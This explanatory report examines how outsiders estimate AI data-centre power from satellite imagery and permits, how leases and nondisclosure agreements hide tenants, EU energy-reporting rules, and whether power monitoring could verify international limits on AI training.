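Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the computers' power. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, then calculates:

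- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- total site power = IT power × peak overhead ratio

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. If a building has 50 cooling units of 2.2 MW each and a cooling overhead of 1.1, its IT power would be 100 MW. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak overhead ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, so the whole site could draw 120 MW or 140 MW, depending on who runs it.

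For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven towers of two fans each, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI has confirmed the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the estimate was nearly perfect in both. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same data. They calculate that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The building in the example would then probably have between 71 MW and 140 MW of IT power.

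Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. When the researchers mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not cover them.

Air-quality permits help outsiders check how much power a site can use. A data centre normally needs one for its back-up diesel generators, and it lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Back-up capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly often lower. A site with its own gas turbines needs a permit for those too, so hybrid power can give outsiders more evidence. However, equipment can start running before its permit is issued, as xAI's gas turbines did in Memphis.

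Epoch AI had six sources for the power draw of each building at Stargate Abilene, with figures ranging from 139 MW to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Eight such buildings would draw about 1.18 GW, close to the 1.2 GW grid connection.

Epoch AI now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads. It estimates that its database held 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be easy enough to find but outside the database's focus. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out any that opened before 2024. But it acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

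Some outsiders can buy better information. SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite but sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A hedge fund that buys the model may know more about a new campus than nearby residents do.

### Why the tenant is harder to identify

Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling towers but not the contracts for its use. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a building, it sometimes does not know who uses the site or how much of it they use, because AI developers' deals with cloud companies are often secret. The user can be uncertain even when the chips' owner is known. Epoch AI's entry for *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner but marks the likely user, Google's own AI laboratory Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Leasing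 adds at least one more contract between the building and the user.

Hut 8 describes its tenant at Beacon Point only as a company with a high credit rating, which rules out most companies. The Next Web lists dependence on a single tenant as one of the project's risks, and shareholders have to judge that risk without knowing who the tenant is.

Hut 8 disclosed even less about its December 2026 lease. EconoTimes reports that the company did not name the location, the utility, the equipment supplier or the tenant, which is a developer of frontier AI models. An outsider might still find the building by comparing the company's known sites with new satellite images as construction proceeds, but that would not reveal who had rented it.

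Hut 8's own figures also leave some questions open. In November the company reported about $26.6 billion of contracted AI leases. Adding the $7.2 billion December lease gives $33.8 billion, but Hut 8 announced a total of $35.4 billion. The $1.6 billion difference could come from another contract or a change in how the company counts, but EconoTimes found no explanation.

A site's computing power is also harder to estimate when the tenant is unknown. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a building contains, it infers them from what their owner was buying at the time. A Google building, for example, probably contains Google's own chips. If the tenant is unknown, the researchers have to guess which chips it uses, and mistaking one generation for the next could more than double the estimate.

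### Confidentiality agreements with local officials

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a project. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* that such agreements covered a technology company's negotiations with several state and local officials in Boyce, Louisiana, and that the project took residents by surprise. By July, Shannon McManus, one of the residents who objected, could see the construction site, but the negotiations had already taken place.

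Boyce is not unusual. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, cites an investigation that found dozens of Louisiana officials had signed nondisclosure agreements for large projects, including Amazon's and Meta's data centres.

Companies give several reasons for secrecy. Stacie McDonald, who advises developers on public relations, told an industry conference in November that a developer comparing sites does not want competing towns to learn which properties it is considering. A developer may also want to protect its financing terms, its engineering plans and the names of possible tenants. Landowners would probably ask for more money if they knew Microsoft was the buyer.

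Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* reports another argument, that developers want to avoid "running afoul of insider trading rules". The concern is reasonable. Hut 8's shares rose 14% when it announced the first Beacon Point lease, so an official who knew in advance could have profited.

Both arguments mostly stop applying with time. Once a developer has bought the land, it no longer has to worry about the price, and once it has announced a lease, the lease is no longer inside information. Neither argument explains why Beacon Point's tenant remains unnamed months later. The tenant may want to hide its plans from competitors. Security is a better reason for lasting secrecy, because detailed plans of the power and cooling systems could help an attacker, and a spy would like to know which building holds an AI developer's models. But security would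 not justify hiding a site's water use or tax breaks.

Residents object mainly that they learn about a project too late to influence it. By the time officials can discuss it publicly, they may already have agreed tax breaks for a site that will use local water and electricity. Public authorities also object that secrecy makes duplicate requests for power harder to spot, and Pennsylvania has barred its state agencies from signing confidentiality agreements.

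Some companies have pledged to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments. Saxena reports that Microsoft did so in March, after five Wisconsin communities had signed such agreements. Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. OpenAI made a similar pledge in the week of the midterm elections but kept narrow protections for confidential business information.

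Leasing leaves a large gap in these pledges, because they do not always cover agreements signed by partners or contractors. OpenAI's partners on a Wisconsin project have two confidentiality agreements with a state development agency. A hyperscaler could keep its pledge and still rent a building whose landlord had negotiated in secret. To cover leased sites, the pledge would have to make openness a condition of the lease.

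### Energy reporting in the European Union

The EU requires the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand, which is very small for an AI data centre, to report on the site's energy use. Operators first reported in September 2024 and now report by May 15 each year, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026), a law firm's summary. EUDCA, the European data-centre trade association, lists what they send: seven facts about the site, including its name, location and type, and 18 measures of its energy use and sustainability.

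The public sees much less because the EU's database publishes only aggregated figures. A resident can look up a total but not the report for a nearby data centre. The totals are also incomplete, since only about a third of operators had submitted complete data, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*.

Leased sites are particularly difficult to report on because a colocation landlord has to report on the building, but its tenants may regard information about their servers as confidential. In response, the European Commission's March 2026 draft of new rules would further relax the reporting requirements for colocation operators, according to DLA Piper. This would make reporting easier but give regulators less information about sites where responsibility is already divided between landlord and tenant.

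The same rules would give the public more information about individual sites. The revised draft of July 2026 would give each data centre covered by the duty a public label grading its power usage effectiveness and water use from A to G. The label would also show where the site's energy comes from and how flexible its demand is, according to another law firm's guide, Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Defence sites would be exempt. The Commission published the regulation on September 21, and The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to scrutinise it. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027.

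A resident could learn from a grade how efficient a site is, but not how large it is. Power usage effectiveness is a ratio, so a 1 MW data centre and a 500 MW one can have the same grade. The resident could not identify the tenant from the label's indicators either.

The July draft also requires operators to measure IT energy at each server rack. In a colocation building the tenant owns the racks, so the landlord may need the tenant's help to take these measurements. The European Commission will review the scheme by the end of 2028 and may then consider auditing the reports. A separate consultation on minimum performance standards is open until December 14, 2026, according to the Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

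### Could power use support a limit on AI training?

Some proposals for slowing AI development would have governments agree to limit the size of training runs. Each government would then want to know whether the others were complying. Checking this from outside would depend on three claims being true: that training an advanced model requires a large site, that outsiders can see large sites, and that they can tell from a site's power use what the site is being used for.

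The size of site needed depends on the limit. The table uses the earlier assumptions for Nvidia's Rubin chips (2.5 kW per GPU and 40% utilisation) and assumes the developer has 90 days to train the model.

| Operations in the training run | IT load needed, 16-bit | IT load needed, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 20 MW | 5 MW |
| 9.4 × 10^26 | 189 MW | 43 MW |
| 10^28 | 2,010 MW | 459 MW |

The first row describes much of the current frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The others may have taken more. The second row is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is the highest estimate for any notable model, according to Our World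 in Data. About half of the notable models in that database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

A limit of 10^26 operations would therefore apply to sites far smaller than those in the news. A limit of 10^28 would be much easier to check. The largest site in Epoch AI's list has 1,037 MW of IT power and the fifth-largest has 473 MW, so very few known sites could complete a run of that size in 90 days, even with 8-bit numbers. But a limit that high would not have applied to any model released so far.

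Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. If developers halved the computing needed for a given model each year, a run that takes 189 MW today would take about 47 MW in two years, even without better chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers share better algorithms publicly, on the assumption that governments were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if small clusters are enough.

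Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would take about 10^26 operations, even with this year's better methods. If he is right, the smallest sites are unimportant for now, but by the table's figures a 20 MW site would be large enough to matter.

Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a finished model does more computing each time it answers. Rules based only on the scale of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would miss much of the resulting improvement.

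### What outsiders would miss

The strongest of the three claims is that large sites are visible. Abilene needs a plot larger than 450 football pitches, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and nobody could hide that from a satellite. A 20 MW data centre is harder to pick out because it resembles thousands of ordinary buildings. The published error rates may be too low for a country trying to break an agreement, because they come from sites whose builders had little reason to conceal them. A government with its own satellites and intelligence agencies would do better than a small research group, but it is hard to say by how much.

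Spreading a training run over several sites makes each one less conspicuous, but it doesn't reduce the total power needed, and exchanging data between distant buildings can slow the work. An agreement could therefore limit the combined capacity that each developer uses. Checking that limit would require a list of every site where the developer was a tenant, which is what leases and confidentiality agreements most often hide. If developers built their own sites, an outsider could at least add up each company's buildings.

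Outsiders can tell little from a site's power use about what work its servers are doing. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres it covers use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. A site using 70% of its capacity could be training one large model, running hundreds of experiments, answering users' questions or doing all three. Grid-meter readings from a hybrid site are also incomplete, because they exclude power from the site's own turbines. The firms that manage the servers can measure much more than outsiders can.

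Anthropic's spending suggests that one training run can be a small part of a developer's computing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Performing 10^26 operations on H100 chips, at 40% utilisation and the November rental price of $3.10 an hour, would cost about $217 million, or roughly 2% of that quarter's spending. A company could hide a prohibited run of that size among its legitimate work without noticeably changing its total power use.

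Power can still set an upper limit on the computation a site could perform. A site with 100 MW of IT load and Rubin chips could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in a year with 16-bit numbers, or nearly 9 × 10^27 with 8-bit numbers, but not 10^28. Outsiders could also check compliance with an agreement to stop building large data centres fairly well, because they would only have to look for construction. They could not check compliance with an agreement that allowed the buildings but restricted training inside them.

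That kind of agreement needs information from the developers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing among serving customers, safety work and research to make models more capable, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Governments or companies could then cap the share used for capability research, perhaps at 15%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

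An auditor would have to know about all of a developer's computing before checking how the developer divided it. If the developer left out a leased hall, its percentages could be accurate for every site the auditor saw and still be wrong overall. The auditor could compare the developer's payments with its list of sites, then ask landlords and cloud providers to confirm the capacity they had supplied, though leases would have to allow those firms to answer.
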